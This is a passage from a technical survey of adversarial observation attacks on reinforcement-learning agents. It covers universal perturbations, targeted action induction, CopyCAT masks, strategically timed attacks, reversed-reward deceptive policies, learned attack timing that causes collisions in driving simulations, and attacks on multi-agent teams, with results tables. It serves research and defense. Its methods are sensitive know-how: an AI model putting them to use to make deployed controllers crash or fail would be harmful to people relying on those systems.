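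Tekgul and Marchal examined how much time an attacker has. Their Atari games ran at 60 frames per second, and the agent chose an action every four frames, which leaves 67 milliseconds between decisions. On faster hardware than that of Ali and colleagues, FGSM took 1.3 milliseconds against a Pong DQN agent, while the agent needed 0.4 milliseconds to respond. Because FGSM took longer than the agent's response, Tekgul and Marchal class it as too slow for real time. This standard is strict, since 1.3 milliseconds is far shorter than the gap between decisions. An attacker who can briefly delay an image has time for FGSM and even for 20 iterations, which would take roughly 26 milliseconds at the same speed, but one who must deliver the image without any delay has time for neither.

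A full attack alters all four images in an Atari agent's observation, which is also difficult. By the time the newest image arrives, the agent may already have stored clean copies of the other three in memory that the attacker cannot change.

Tekgul and Marchal compute the perturbation in advance. It is universal, meaning that the attacker can add the same pattern to any observation. The attacker first records one episode of the agent's play and copies its network, then keeps the observations in which the agent clearly prefers some actions to others, since mistakes there should do the most damage. The attacker goes through these observations in turn and, whenever the current pattern fails to change the agent's action, adds the smallest further change that does, keeping the total within the budget. The attacker stops when the pattern changes the action in 95% of the recorded observations,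 or after a maximum number of passes.

DeepFool, an iterative method, finds the smallest additional change. It treats the network as linear, moves to the nearest boundary between two actions, and repeats with a new gradient until the action changes. The attack needs many gradient steps, but the attacker takes them all before the game begins. For the Pong DQN agent, preparing the pattern took about 36 seconds, and adding it to an observation took 0.027 milliseconds.

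A second version uses one pattern for all four images, so the attacker can add it to each image as it arrives and the agent never stores a clean one. This version took about 138 seconds to prepare.

However, universal attacks are somewhat less effective at small budgets. FGSM, which tailors the perturbation to each observation, was the most damaging attack overall on the Atari agents. The first universal attack came second in almost every case, and it cut the return by more than half in every case once the budget reached 0.004. At 0.01, all the computed attacks destroyed the agents' performance, except those on a PPO agent that played Freeway.

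Simulated robots were harder to fool, and the attacks needed budgets of 0.2 or more to work well. Tekgul and Marchal attribute this to the loss they used for robots with continuous actions, which favors perturbations that make the agent's critic network assign the situation a low value. Such a perturbation does not necessarily lead the agent to a bad action.

A single pattern also gives the attacker no control over which wrong action the agent takes. Tekgul and Marchal describe earlier work in which Hussenot and colleagues prepared a separate universal perturbation for each action, so that the attacker could switch between them during the game.

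## Making the agent take one chosen action

Action induction needs a different loss from an untargeted attack and often a larger perturbation, because the chosen action must rank above every alternative. Sometimes no permitted perturbation can induce the chosen action. We assume for now that the attacker has already chosen an action $a^\dagger$.

### Losses for a discrete choice

Huang and colleagues' untargeted attack of 2017 raises the cross-entropy loss for the agent's preferred action $a^*$. To induce $a^\dagger$, the attacker instead lowers the same loss for that action:

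$$L_{\text{CE}}(\hat s) = -\log \pi(a^\dagger \mid \hat s)$$

The only change to FGSM and PGD is that they step against the gradient's sign instead of along it. For a Q-network, softmax again turns the $Q$ values into probabilities.

Write $z_a(\hat s)$ for the score of action $a$, meaning its $Q$ value or the policy network's output before the softmax. The gradient is then

$$\nabla L_{\text{CE}} = \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s)\, \nabla z_a(\hat s) - \nabla z_{a^\dagger}(\hat s)$$

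A step against the gradient of the loss pushes the chosen action's score up and the other actions' scores down in proportion to their current probabilities. Among those other actions, it therefore pushes hardest on the one the agent is most likely to take.

This loss never reaches zero, so the attack keeps working after the action has flipped. The margin loss, which is Carlini and Wagner's measure with $\kappa = 0$, stops there:

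$$L_{\text{margin}}(\hat s) = \max\Big(0,\; \max_{a \ne a^\dagger} z_a(\hat s) - z_{a^\dagger}(\hat s)\Big)$$

Because the margin loss considers only the strongest rival, it can disagree with cross-entropy about which observation is better. Suppose that an attacker has found two permitted observations for an agent with three actions, and computes the margin from probabilities:

| Observation | Chosen action | First rival | Second rival | Cross-entropy | Margin loss |
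|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0 |

Cross-entropy ranks A as the better result because the chosen action is more probable there, even though it still comes second. This ranking is right for an agent that samples actions according to their probabilities, since it takes the chosen action more often under A. But an agent that always takes its most probable action takes the chosen one only under B, so Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, define their attack on deterministic agents by the margin. They add that cross-entropy can be used instead in practice.

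### Continuous actions

A robot's action is a list of motor forces or angles, so there are no rivals to outscore. The attacker instead minimises the squared distance between the agent's action and the chosen one:

$$L(\hat s) = \lVert \pi(\hat s) - a^\dagger \rVert_2^2$$

Here $\pi(\hat s)$ is the action of a deterministic agent, or the mean if the agent draws from a normal distribution. An attack can now partly succeed. Suppose a car's steering network outputs 0 degrees, and permitted observations can move its output anywhere between −2 and +6. An attacker who wants −5 can get only as close as −2, which may be enough. If the agent controls several joints, the loss adds up their errors, so the attack may increase the error in one joint to reduce the others' errors by more.

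The untargeted counterpart is the maximal action difference (MAD) attack, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020. It moves the agent's action as far as possible from what it would have been:

$$\max_{\hat s \in B(s)} \big(\pi(s) - \pi(\hat s)\big)^\top \Sigma^{-1} \big(\pi(s) - \pi(\hat s)\big)$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the agent's action distribution. Dividing by it gives more weight to shifts in joints where the agent's actions normally vary little. Up to a constant factor, the expression is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the original and altered action distributions, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. In the steering example, MAD chooses +6 whether the danger lies to the left or right.

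FGSM has no direction to follow if it starts from the true observation with the MAD objective, because the objective is at its minimum of zero there and its gradient is also zero. Zhang and colleagues solve this by adding random noise to the gradient steps. The squared distance to a different action normally has a usable gradient from the start.

Changing an action by a large amount does not necessarily do much harm. Zhang and colleagues attacked simulated robots trained with PPO. MAD cut the average return of a humanoid from 5,271 to 1,140 and that of a one-legged hopper from 3,168 to 1,505. But it only cut the return of a two-legged walker from 4,620 to 4,469, hardly less than the 4,480 under random noise. Another of their attacks, Robust Sarsa, trains its own estimate of $Q$ and looks for the observation that triggers the lowest-valued action. With the same budget, it cut the walker's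 return to 914, which shows that the walker was vulnerable but MAD had pushed it towards actions it could survive.

### When a chosen action is within reach

Suppose that the scores are linear, with weights $w_a$ for each action. To overtake the current action $a^*$, the chosen action must close the gap between their scores. As with FGSM on a single linear score, the best maximum-norm perturbation closes the gap by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute differences between their weights. Overtaking therefore requires

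$$\epsilon \ge \frac{z_{a^*}(s) - z_{a^\dagger}(s)}{\lVert w_{a^\dagger} - w_{a^*} \rVert_1}$$

The same ratio appears in *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015), the method that Tekgul and Marchal later used to build their universal perturbations.

Take an agent with two alternatives to its current action:

| Alternative | Score gap | Sum of absolute weight differences | Budget needed to overtake | Most that a budget of 0.01 can close |
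|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 50 | 0.008 | 0.5 |
| Second | 1.0 | 80 | 0.0125 | 0.8 |

At a budget of 0.01, only the first action can overtake the current one. Whether an action can do so depends on its weights as well as its gap. If the second action's weights differed from the current action's by 200 in total, it would need a budget of 0.005, despite its larger gap.

When scores are linear, the smallest of these ratios is the size of perturbation an untargeted attack needs, because the agent switches as soon as any other action scores higher than its current one. For a chosen action, that action's ratio gives only a minimum size, because the same perturbation must also make the action score higher than all the others.

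Sometimes no perturbation can make the agent take the chosen action. For example, an agent might receive one sensor reading, which the attacker shifts by $u$, and score its actions as 1 for "stay", $0.5 + u$ for "up" and $0.2 + 2u$ for "down". "Up" scores higher than "stay" only when $u$ is above 0.5, and higher than "down" only when $u$ is below 0.3. Increasing $u$ raises the score of "up" but raises the score of "down" twice as fast. No shift satisfies both conditions, so no budget is large enough to make this agent choose "up".

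Each rival action splits the possible observations between those where it scores higher and those where the chosen action does. The agent takes the chosen action only in the region where that action outscores every rival. If the scores are linear, this region has flat faces, and the attacker can check exactly whether any of it lies within the budget. A deep network's boundaries are curved, and its gradient at the true observation approximates them only near that observation, so DeepFool recomputes its linear approximation after every step. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that even then the method may miss the smallest perturbation.

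A guarantee for a deep network requires a limit on how steeply its scores can change. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) replaces the weight differences with the local Lipschitz constant. For a maximum-norm budget, this is the largest sum of absolute slopes of the score difference $z_{a^*} - z_{a^\dagger}$ anywhere in the permitted region. If the budget is smaller than the gap divided by this constant, no attack can induce the action. Suppose the second action's sum of slopes is 80 at the true observation but reaches 125 elsewhere in the region. The linear estimate of 0.0125 is then unreliable, and the guarantee rules out only attacks with budgets below 0.008. Larger budgets may or may not be enough to induce the action.

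Finding the steepest point in a large network is hard, so Weng and colleagues sample gradients around the input and extrapolate to the maximum. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a recent review, describes this as estimating the end-point of a reverse Weibull distribution, a standard model for the largest values in a sample. The result is an estimate because the samples may miss a steep point.

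Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, approach the problem from the side of the actions. For a deterministic agent, they define the set of actions that an attacker can induce in a given state:

$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{adv}}(s, \pi) = \{a : \pi(\hat s) = a \text{ for some } \hat s \in B(s)\}$$

To approximate the set of actions that an attacker can induce, convex relaxation computes upper and lower bounds on the network's outputs layer by layer. The bounds are conservative, so the resulting set contains every action the attacker can induce and perhaps some they cannot. Running attacks instead may miss some reachable actions, because a successful attack proves that an action is reachable but a failed one doesn't prove that it is unreachable.

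There can be a wide gap between the changes an attack produces and those that bounds can rule out. Zhang and colleagues trained a Pong agent to keep its preferred action under PGD perturbations. It kept a perfect score when they attacked it with PGD at a budget of 1/255, but their bounds could not certify that any of its actions would stay the same. Either PGD missed perturbations that would change the agent's actions, or the bounds were too loose to show that none existed.

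### Replacing one policy with another

Altering what an agent observes has the same effect as swapping its policy. If an attacker $\nu$ shows the agent $\nu(s)$ in place of $s$, the environment receives actions from a new policy, $\pi_\nu(\cdot \mid s) = \pi(\cdot \mid \nu(s))$. Sun, Zheng and colleagues collect all the policies that an attacker can produce in this way:

$$\mathcal{B}_\epsilon(\pi) = \{\pi_\nu : \nu(s) \in B(s) \text{ for every state } s\}$$

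The attacker picks the false observation separately in each state, so the set of policies it can induce contains every combination of the behaviours available in the individual states. If the attacker can induce any of three actions in each of ten states, the set contains $3^{10}$, or 59,049, deterministic policies. An attacker can make the agent follow another policy if and only if it can induce that policy's action in every state the agent visits. A single action that the attacker cannot induce can make the attack fail if that action is needed at a critical moment.

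This view makes the attacker's problem smaller. An Atari observation has 28,224 numbers, but the agent has at most 18 actions, and the environment responds only to the action. The attacker can therefore plan in terms of actions and compute the pixel changes separately. Sun, Zheng and colleagues divide their attack this way. One component proposes a change to the policy, and the other computes a perturbation that produces that change as closely as the budget allows.

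### Agents that draw their actions at random

With a stochastic policy, the attacker can make an action more likely but cannot guarantee it. If an attack raises the probability of "down" to 0.7 at every time step, the agent has less than a 3% chance of moving down ten times in a row. At 0.99, the chance is about 90%.

Continuous actions have the same problem. If a joint's action follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the attacker places the mean exactly on target, the action will still land within 0.1 of the target only 38% of the time. In many policy networks, the standard deviation does not depend on the observation, so no perturbation can narrow the spread.

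*Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective* criticises attacks that aim at a single sampled action, because they have little effect on the distribution as a whole, particularly when actions are continuous. Its alternative runs PGD on a measure of how similar the original and altered distributions are. Sun, Zheng and colleagues also work with the whole distribution, but they let the attacker specify the direction of the change. For an agent with discrete actions, they maximise

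$$\lVert \pi(\cdot \mid \hat s) - \pi(\cdot \mid s) \rVert + \lambda \cos\big(\pi(\cdot \mid \hat s) - \pi(\cdot \mid s),\; d\big)$$

The vector $d$ lists the desired changes in probability, which sum to zero. If the goal is to move probability from "up" to "down", $d$ is positive for "down", negative for "up" and zero for "stay". The first term rewards a large shift, and the cosine rewards a shift in the right direction. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between them, and they report that the attack is not sensitive to its value.

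The difficulty often disappears after training. Liang and colleagues note that agents usually act at random while they learn, to explore, and then act deterministically once deployed.

### How often the agent obeys

Ali and colleagues picked the actions they induced in Atari agents at random, so the actions didn't produce purposeful behaviour. PGD also has to compute a new perturbation for each observation. In *CopyCAT*, Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin (2019) set out to make an agent follow a complete policy chosen by the attacker, with almost no computation during the game.

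CopyCAT prepares one perturbation, or mask, for each action. The attacker first records 10,000 observations while the agent plays. For each action $a$, the attacker uses many gradient steps to find the mask $\delta_a$ that maximises the average of $\log \pi(a \mid o + \delta_a)$ over the recorded observations $o$, while keeping every pixel's change within the budget and penalising masks with a large Euclidean norm. During the game, the target policy selects an action for the current situation, and the attacker adds the matching mask to the newest image, leaving the earlier images in the agent's memory unchanged.

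Hussenot and colleagues tested the attack on DQN agents, using a Rainbow agent, trained with a stronger algorithm, as the target policy. A successful attack should therefore improve the victim's play. This is a demanding test because almost any interference can lower a score, but raising it to Rainbow's level requires making the victim take the right action nearly all the time. They attacked five DQN agents in each of three games, Space Invaders, HERO and Air Raid, with 80 runs per agent.

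With a large enough perturbation budget, CopyCAT made the agents take the chosen action more than 99% of the time, and their scores reached Rainbow's. A targeted FGSM attack on the newest image succeeded at most about 75% of the time on Space Invaders, and its scores did not reach Rainbow's in any of the three games. CopyCAT's scores were also below Rainbow's when a smaller budget limited its success rate to 85%. An Atari agent makes about 15 decisions a second, so at 85% it fails to take the chosen action more than twice a second, which is enough to ruin a skilled policy.

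These percentages overstate how many actions the attack changed, because they include time steps at which the two policies would have agreed anyway. The scores are better evidence of control. Reliable control also required a fairly large budget of about 0.04, or ten brightness levels out of 255, whereas Huang and colleagues had halved many agents' scores with 0.001.

Schott and colleagues write that precomputed perturbations require little computation but are less effective than those tailored to each observation. CopyCAT's advantage over FGSM does not contradict this, because each CopyCAT mask is computed over many gradient steps. Hussenot and colleagues did not include iterative attacks in the comparison because they considered such attacks too slow to run during a game.

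Hussenot and colleagues also attacked untrained DQN agents, which had random weights and no skill at the game. Both CopyCAT and FGSM could make these agents follow Rainbow's policy, so all the skill came from that policy. FGSM did at least as well as CopyCAT. In a preliminary test on Air Raid without access to the victim's weights, they computed masks on four surrogates and picked the best by querying the victim. This worked less well than using the victim's own gradients.

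For continuous actions, *SEBA* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) measured how often one component of a simulated robot's action fell within a chosen interval. Each component ranges from −1 to 1, and the intervals cover a tenth of that range. The robots acted on camera images, which the attack perturbed within a budget of 8/255. The attack trains a network in advance to generate a perturbation for each image, without access to the agent's weights or gradients.

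| Task | Component | Chosen interval | Success, PGD | Success, SEBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah Run | 4 of 6 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 60.8% | 96.6% |
| Walker Walk | 5 of 6 | −0.6 to −0.4 | 37.2% | 91.3% |
| Walker Run | 2 of 6 | −0.7 to −0.5 | 58.0% | 95.6% |
| Reacher Hard | 2 of 2 | 0.0 to 0.2 | 46.2% | 93.2% |
| Hopper Stand | 3 of 4 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 76.6% | 98.8% |

SEBA did much better than PGD, even though PGD had access to the gradients. But Huang, Jin and colleagues do not report how often each component falls in its interval without an attack, so we can't tell from the table how much of the success is due to the perturbations. They also controlled only one component at a time and left the others free. If each of the walker's six components fell in its interval 91.3% of the time, and the successes were independent, all six would do so together at only about 58% of time steps.

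## Choosing the action to induce, and the moment to do it

In adaptive action induction, the attacker applies a rule to the current situation at each time step to decide whether to induce an action and, if so, which one. If the rule gives an action $a_t^\dagger$, the attacker computes a perturbation $\delta_t$ to induce it, for example with PGD. Otherwise, the attacker leaves the agent alone. The agent acts, the environment changes, and the attacker applies the rule again to the new situation. If a perturbation fails, the next choice can take that failure into account.

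Leaving the agent alone is often sensible, because each perturbation takes computing time and gives a defender another chance to notice the attack. Let $x_t$ be 1 when the attacker perturbs the observation and 0 otherwise. The agent then observes

$$\hat s_t = s_t + x_t\,\delta_t, \qquad \sum_t x_t \le \Gamma$$

where $\Gamma$ is the largest number of time steps that the attacker may perturb in one episode. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, set out the problem in this form and explained why it is so hard to solve exactly. An episode of 30 time steps has $2^{30}$ possible attack schedules, more than a billion, and every perturbation can change the observations that follow. Attackers therefore use simpler rules, which differ mainly in how much of the future they take into account.

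### Attacking when the agent has a strong preference

Lin and colleagues' own rule uses only the agent's outputs at the current time step. For a policy network, they measure the gap between the most and least probable actions:

$$c(s) = \max_a \pi(a \mid s) - \min_a \pi(a \mid s)$$

The attacker perturbs the observation only when $c(s)$ reaches a threshold $\beta$, and then induces the agent's least preferred action. The reasoning is that an agent with no clear preference loses little by taking the wrong action, while a strong preference suggests that a mistake would be expensive. For a Q-network, the attacker first converts the $Q$ values into probabilities with a softmax:

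$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/T}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ controls how sharply the probabilities respond to differences in value. Lin and colleagues set it to 1.

A game of Pong illustrates the rule. At time step 25 of one episode, the ball is far from the agent's paddle, $c$ is below the threshold, and a perturbation has no effect on the score. At time step 84, the ball is close and the agent strongly prefers to move up. A small perturbation makes it move down instead, so it misses the ball.

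They tested this "strategically timed" attack on DQN and A3C agents in five Atari games, using Carlini-Wagner perturbations. On average, attacking 25% of the time steps reduced the return as much as attacking all of them. That is still nearly four perturbations a second for an agent that makes 15 decisions a second. The figure is also a best case, because they tried a range of thresholds and reported the lowest attack rate that matched the full attack. A real attacker must set $\beta$ without knowing which value will work. (The same paper introduces the "enchanting attack", which plans a series of actions to lead the agent to a chosen state.)

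### When a strong preference misleads

The preference gap can be small at a dangerous moment. Suppose an Atari agent has 18 actions, of which 17 are equally good and one is fatal. If the agent spreads its probability evenly over the 17 safe actions, $c$ is 1/17, or about 0.06, and the attacker passes up the chance to end the game. The gap can also be large when the choice hardly matters, since an agent may have learned to choose one of two almost equal actions 99% of the time.

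Another problem is that the gap depends on where the agent is now, not on where an attacker could take it. For example, a robot might be in a corridor with its goal five squares ahead and a drop two squares behind. It can move forward, stay or move back. It loses 1 point each time step, and another 100 if it falls.

| Position | $Q$, forward | $Q$, stay | $Q$, back | $c$ at $T = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
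| Start, two squares from the drop | −5 | −6 | −7 | 0.58 |
| One square from the drop | −6 | −7 | −101 | 0.73 |

The value of $c$ is 0.58 at the start and at every square between it and the goal. With a threshold of 0.6, the attacker waits for a critical moment and never acts, because the robot walks away from the drop. A threshold of 0.5 works, but only because it makes the attacker act at every time step. The rule also depends on the units of reward. If every reward were multiplied by ten, $c$ would be almost 1 everywhere, and no threshold could usefully separate the squares.

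In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues (2021) constructed two grid worlds, each with a reward and a penalty. In the first, the paths to the reward and the penalty both require the agent to move right at the same square, so an attacker who changes the agent's action at every time step keeps it away from the penalty. In the second, the attacker may also leave the agent's action unchanged, but the perturbation method can induce only one alternative action at the crucial square, and that action does not lead towards the penalty.

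Qiaoben and colleagues class the strategically timed attack as untargeted. The attack does target the agent's least preferred action, but their objection still applies because the attacker can choose only between that action and the agent's usual one.

Qiaoben and colleagues argue that several earlier targeted attacks are weak because they assume that the attack will hardly affect the agent's later behaviour. These attacks rely on the agent's own $Q$ value for an action, which is its expected return if it follows its own policy afterwards. In the corridor, the agent's value for moving back from the start is −7, because under its own policy it would then turn round and walk to the goal. If the attacker is going to make it move back again, the true value is −102. Qiaoben and colleagues call the first estimate "pessimistic". Their "optimistic" alternative assumes that the attacked agent will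 perform about as badly as the worst possible policy.

### Following a policy with the opposite goal

An attacker can train such a policy. In Behzadan and Munir's 2017 attack, the attacker trains a DQN on the negative of the Pong score, so that it learns to lose, and perturbs every observation to make the target take the action this DQN chooses. The attacker cannot access the target's weights, so it trains a second DQN on the target's observations as a surrogate. It computes the perturbations with the Jacobian saliency map algorithm (JSMA), which estimates how much each pixel affects each output and alters the most useful pixels first.

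To check that the perturbations worked, Behzadan and Munir repeatedly sampled 100 observations while the agent was learning and tried to induce a random action in each. When they had access to the network's gradients, JSMA succeeded every time. The success rate of FGSM with a fixed budget fell during training by about one percentage point per 100,000 observations.

In the full attack, the agent's score soon fell below that of an unattacked agent and stayed there. This result combines two kinds of damage because the target was still learning. A DQN adjusts its estimate for the last action towards

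$$r_{t+1} + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat Q(s_{t+1}, a')$$

where $\hat Q$ is an older copy of the network. A false image in place of $s_{t+1}$ changes this target, so it can teach the agent the wrong values as well as make it choose the wrong move. The experiment does not show how much the induced moves alone would have cost an agent with fixed weights.

Qiaoben and colleagues answered that question with agents that had finished training. Their attack has two stages. The attacker first trains a "deceptive" policy $\pi^-$ in the same environment with the reward reversed. During the attack, PGD then looks for the observation that brings the agent's action probabilities as close as possible to those of $\pi^-$:

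$$\min_{\hat s \in B(s)} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)\,\big\|\,\pi^-(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The deceptive policy acts on the true situation, while the agent acts on the false one.

They attacked simulated robots trained with PPO, with a maximum-norm budget of 0.07 for the hopper and 0.15 for the others. The table gives average returns over 50 episodes. The "learned attacker" is a policy trained with reinforcement learning to produce the perturbations directly, an approach based on proofs about the best possible attack over an episode.

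| Robot | No attack | Random noise | MAD | Robust Sarsa | Learned attacker | Two-stage attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,861 | 5,528 | 1,648 | 413 | −493 | −841 |
| Hopper | 3,290 | 2,850 | 1,869 | 2,808 | 637 | 112 |
| Walker | 4,491 | 4,275 | 902 | 1,299 | 880 | −30 |
| Half-cheetah | 7,102 | 5,336 | 1,799 | 339 | −658 | −315 |

The two-stage attack did the most damage to three of the four robots, and it made the walker go backwards. MAD, which only pushes the action as far as possible from the original, left every robot with a clearly positive return. Planning the harm therefore mattered a good deal, although the two methods also compute different perturbations.

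The Atari results are similar but rest on only five episodes each. With ten iterations of PGD, the two-stage attack cut a DQN agent's return on Space Invaders from 509 to zero and on Q*bert from 9,402 to 14. Random noise alone reduced the Space Invaders return to 217, so that agent was already fragile. More iterations usually strengthened the attack, as expected when the attacker wants particular actions, but against an A2C agent on Q*bert the return was 47 under FGSM and 301 under PGD.

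Losing is often easier to learn than winning, and the deceptive policy needed much less training than the agents did. It took one million time steps in each Atari game, compared with 10 million for the DQN agents and 40 million for the A2C agents.

The attack depends on how closely the agent can be made to match the deceptive policy. Qiaoben and colleagues prove an upper bound on the attacked agent's return. If $\pi^-$ really is the worst policy, and $H$ stands for $1/(1-\gamma)$, the bound is

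$$R(\pi_\nu) \le R(\pi^-) + C H\big(\beta_1 + \gamma H \sqrt{2\beta_0}\,\big)$$

Here $\pi_\nu$ is the agent's behaviour under attack, $\beta_0$ is the largest divergence between the two policies in any state, and $\beta_1$ is the largest relative difference between their action probabilities. $C$ is the most that the agent's choice at a single time step can change the expected return if the deceptive policy acts from then on. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $H$ is 100, and a divergence of only 0.0002 adds 198 times $C$ to the bound. The proof therefore guarantees a near-worst outcome only when the two policies match almost perfectly, and the experiments are much better evidence than the theorem that the attack works.

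The deceptive policy's training also does not account for which actions the attacker will be able to induce. The policy may therefore lead the agent towards a state where the attacker cannot induce the decisive action, when a less ambitious plan would have worked.

### Learning when to attack

Reversing the reward does not always give the attacker the right goal. In *Less is More*, Fan, Lei and colleagues (2024) trained agents to make an unprotected left turn in a traffic simulator. At each time step, the agent earns its speed as a fraction of the maximum, and it loses 1 point for a collision. An episode lasts at most 30 time steps, so an agent whose car is stopped at the start misses out on almost 30 points, more than it would lose by crashing halfway through. An attacker trained on the reversed reward could therefore learn to make the car stop, so Fan and colleagues rewarded their attacker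 only for collisions.

They also object to hand-set thresholds, which need tuning for every task, and train the attacker to choose when to attack. This idea goes back to *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which proposed two attacks. The "critical point" attack uses a model of the task to predict future states and estimate the damage from each possible plan. The "antagonist" attack, which needs no such model, trains a policy with two outputs, a number $p_t$ and an action, and the attacker induces the action whenever $p_t$ exceeds 0.5. A survey, *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), reports that the critical point attack needed one perturbed time step in a car-racing simulator and two in Pong and Breakout. The antagonist attack needed fewer than five in four simulated robot tasks.

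Fan and colleagues' attacker receives the car's observation, the acceleration the car is about to choose, and the number of attacks left. It outputs the acceleration to induce and a switch that turns the attack on or off. During training, an episode ends when the attacks run out, because the training data would otherwise fill up with time steps at which the attacker could do nothing.

They compared this attacker with three alternatives. The first forces the car to execute the chosen acceleration, which shows what perfect induction would achieve. The second picks accelerations at random and tries to induce them at every time step. The third also attacks at every time step, but learns which accelerations to induce. The table gives collision rates over 100 episodes, with the average number of attacks per episode in brackets. All the perturbations come from PGD.

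| Agent | No attack | Forced actions | Random choices | Learned choices, every time step | Learned choices and timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10% | 100% (1.6) | 39% (25.6) | 95% (18.4) | 96% (2.7) |
| SAC | 0% | 100% (3.9) | 39% (25.8) | 79% (22.8) | 98% (3.4) |
| TD3 | 20% | 94% (1.9) | 73% (22.9) | 99% (17.8) | 90% (2.1) |
| FNI-RL | 2% | 94% (2.8) | 38% (26.0) | 97% (17.1) | 89% (3.0) |

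Inducing actions through perturbations instead of forcing them directly reduced the attack's success by at most five percentage points. Trying to induce random accelerations at every time step, instead of learning which action to induce and when, reduced it by 17 to 59 points, although that attacker perturbed about ten times as many observations. In this task, the choice of action mattered far more than errors in inducing it. FNI-RL, a method designed for safe driving, gave little protection.

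The average number of attacks also stayed low, between 2.6 and 3.6, when Fan and colleagues raised the maximum during training from five to ten. They describe the attack as black-box, but FGSM and PGD both need gradients, so an attacker without the agent's weights would need a surrogate model.

An attacker can be hard to train when it is allowed only a few attacks per episode. It earns a reward only for causing a collision, and with four attempts per episode it may rarely cause one by chance. Fan, Lei and Chang (2025), in *Sharpening the Spear*, address this by first training an "expert" to imitate successful attacks from earlier runs. The new attacker then learns by trial and error and is penalized for departing from the expert, with the penalty shrinking as the attacker's results improve.

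With at most four attacks per episode and a budget of 0.05, this method used about three attacks per episode and caused collisions in 56% to 83% of episodes, depending on the agent and the road layout. The expert helped most where learning from scratch had failed. Against a TD3 agent turning left, the collision rate rose from 39% to 81%, and results became much more consistent across training runs. But against the same type of agent joining a main road, the rate fell from 66% to 56%. The expert was poor at this manoeuvre, and on its own had caused collisions in only 16% of episodes against a PPO agent.

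Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, found that training is also hindered because standard PPO updates both of the attacker's outputs at every time step, even when the switch is off and the chosen acceleration has no effect. Those updates don't help the attacker learn which action to induce. Wei and colleagues split the network into a trigger head and a target-action head, and update the target-action head only when an attack takes place.

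Their attacker may perturb five of the 30 time steps in an episode, using 50 gradient iterations for each. It reduced a PPO driver's success rate from 100% to 17.8% with a perturbation budget of 0.03, and to 10% with a budget of 0.07. A driver trained against such attacks still succeeded 96.3% of the time at 0.03 and 61.3% at 0.07, though it drove more slowly. The step size was a fiftieth of the budget, and a larger one might have made the attack stronger.

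### Choosing which member of a team to mislead

When several agents work together, the attacker must also choose which agent to mislead. *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents AdapAM, which perturbs only one team member's observation at each time step, so the attack is sparse across the team rather than across time.

In AdapAM, one network receives the state of the environment and picks the team member $i$. A second network receives the state and the identity of that member, and picks the action to induce. Choosing both at once would be harder. In a team of 27 agents with ten actions each, it would mean choosing among 270 pairs of member and action, instead of among 27 members and then among ten actions.

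The two networks learn together through soft actor-critic, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that rewards exploration, and their reward is the negative of the team's. During training, the attacker perturbs the chosen agent's observation and records what happens to the team, so an action that would be disastrous but is hard to induce receives little reward. Qiaoben and colleagues' deceptive policy gets no feedback on how hard its actions are to induce.

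AdapAM trains a surrogate for each agent by generative adversarial imitation learning, without using the agents' weights. One network learns to imitate the agent's choices, and another learns to distinguish the imitations from the agent's real behaviour. The attacker then runs a Carlini-Wagner attack on the chosen agent's surrogate, minimising the sum of the perturbation's Euclidean size and the margin loss for the chosen action.

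Chen and colleagues call this a strict black-box setting, but the attacker must still observe the state of the environment and the team's behaviour, know the team's reward, and run many practice episodes.

The eight test environments are four battles in the video game StarCraft, two football scenarios and two navigation tasks. The first six rows of the table give the team's win rate, and the last two give its reward. AdapAM and the other attacks act at every time step.

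| Environment | No attack | AdapAM | Random noise on every agent | Perturbing one fixed agent | Controlling one fixed agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, 1c3s5z | 100% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 17% |
| StarCraft, 8m | 100% | 0% | 6% | 32% | 25% |
| StarCraft, bane_vs_bane | 100% | 22% | 16% | 43% | 36% |
| StarCraft, 27 against 30 | 94% | 28% | 23% | 47% | 39% |
| Football, counterattack | 100% | 0% | 0% | 6% | 5% |
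| Football, 3 against 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 21% | 16% |
| Navigation, spread | −547 | −1,059 | −1,057 | −968 | −1,006 |
| Navigation, reference | −9.7 | −38.8 | −37.7 | −35.1 | −36.8 |

In the battle of 27 agents against 30 opponents, AdapAM reduced the team's win rate from 94% to 28% by misleading one agent at a time. Random noise on all the agents did more damage in this battle and in bane_vs_bane, the other large-team setting. One wrong move probably matters less when many teammates can make up for it.

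AdapAM also did more damage than an attacker with direct control of one fixed agent's actions. That attacker always produces the action it wants, so the choice of agent seems to matter more than perfect control over its actions. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two attacks also choose actions differently. A fourth alternative, which searches for important agents to perturb, reduced the team's reward less than AdapAM did in every environment.

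Random noise looks surprisingly effective here, given how little it did to single agents in other studies. This is partly because the noise changed observations more than AdapAM did. The largest change to any number in an observation averaged 0.31 to 0.40 under noise and 0.10 to 0.19 under AdapAM. The noise also affected every agent at once. The table therefore does not compare the attacks at equal budgets.

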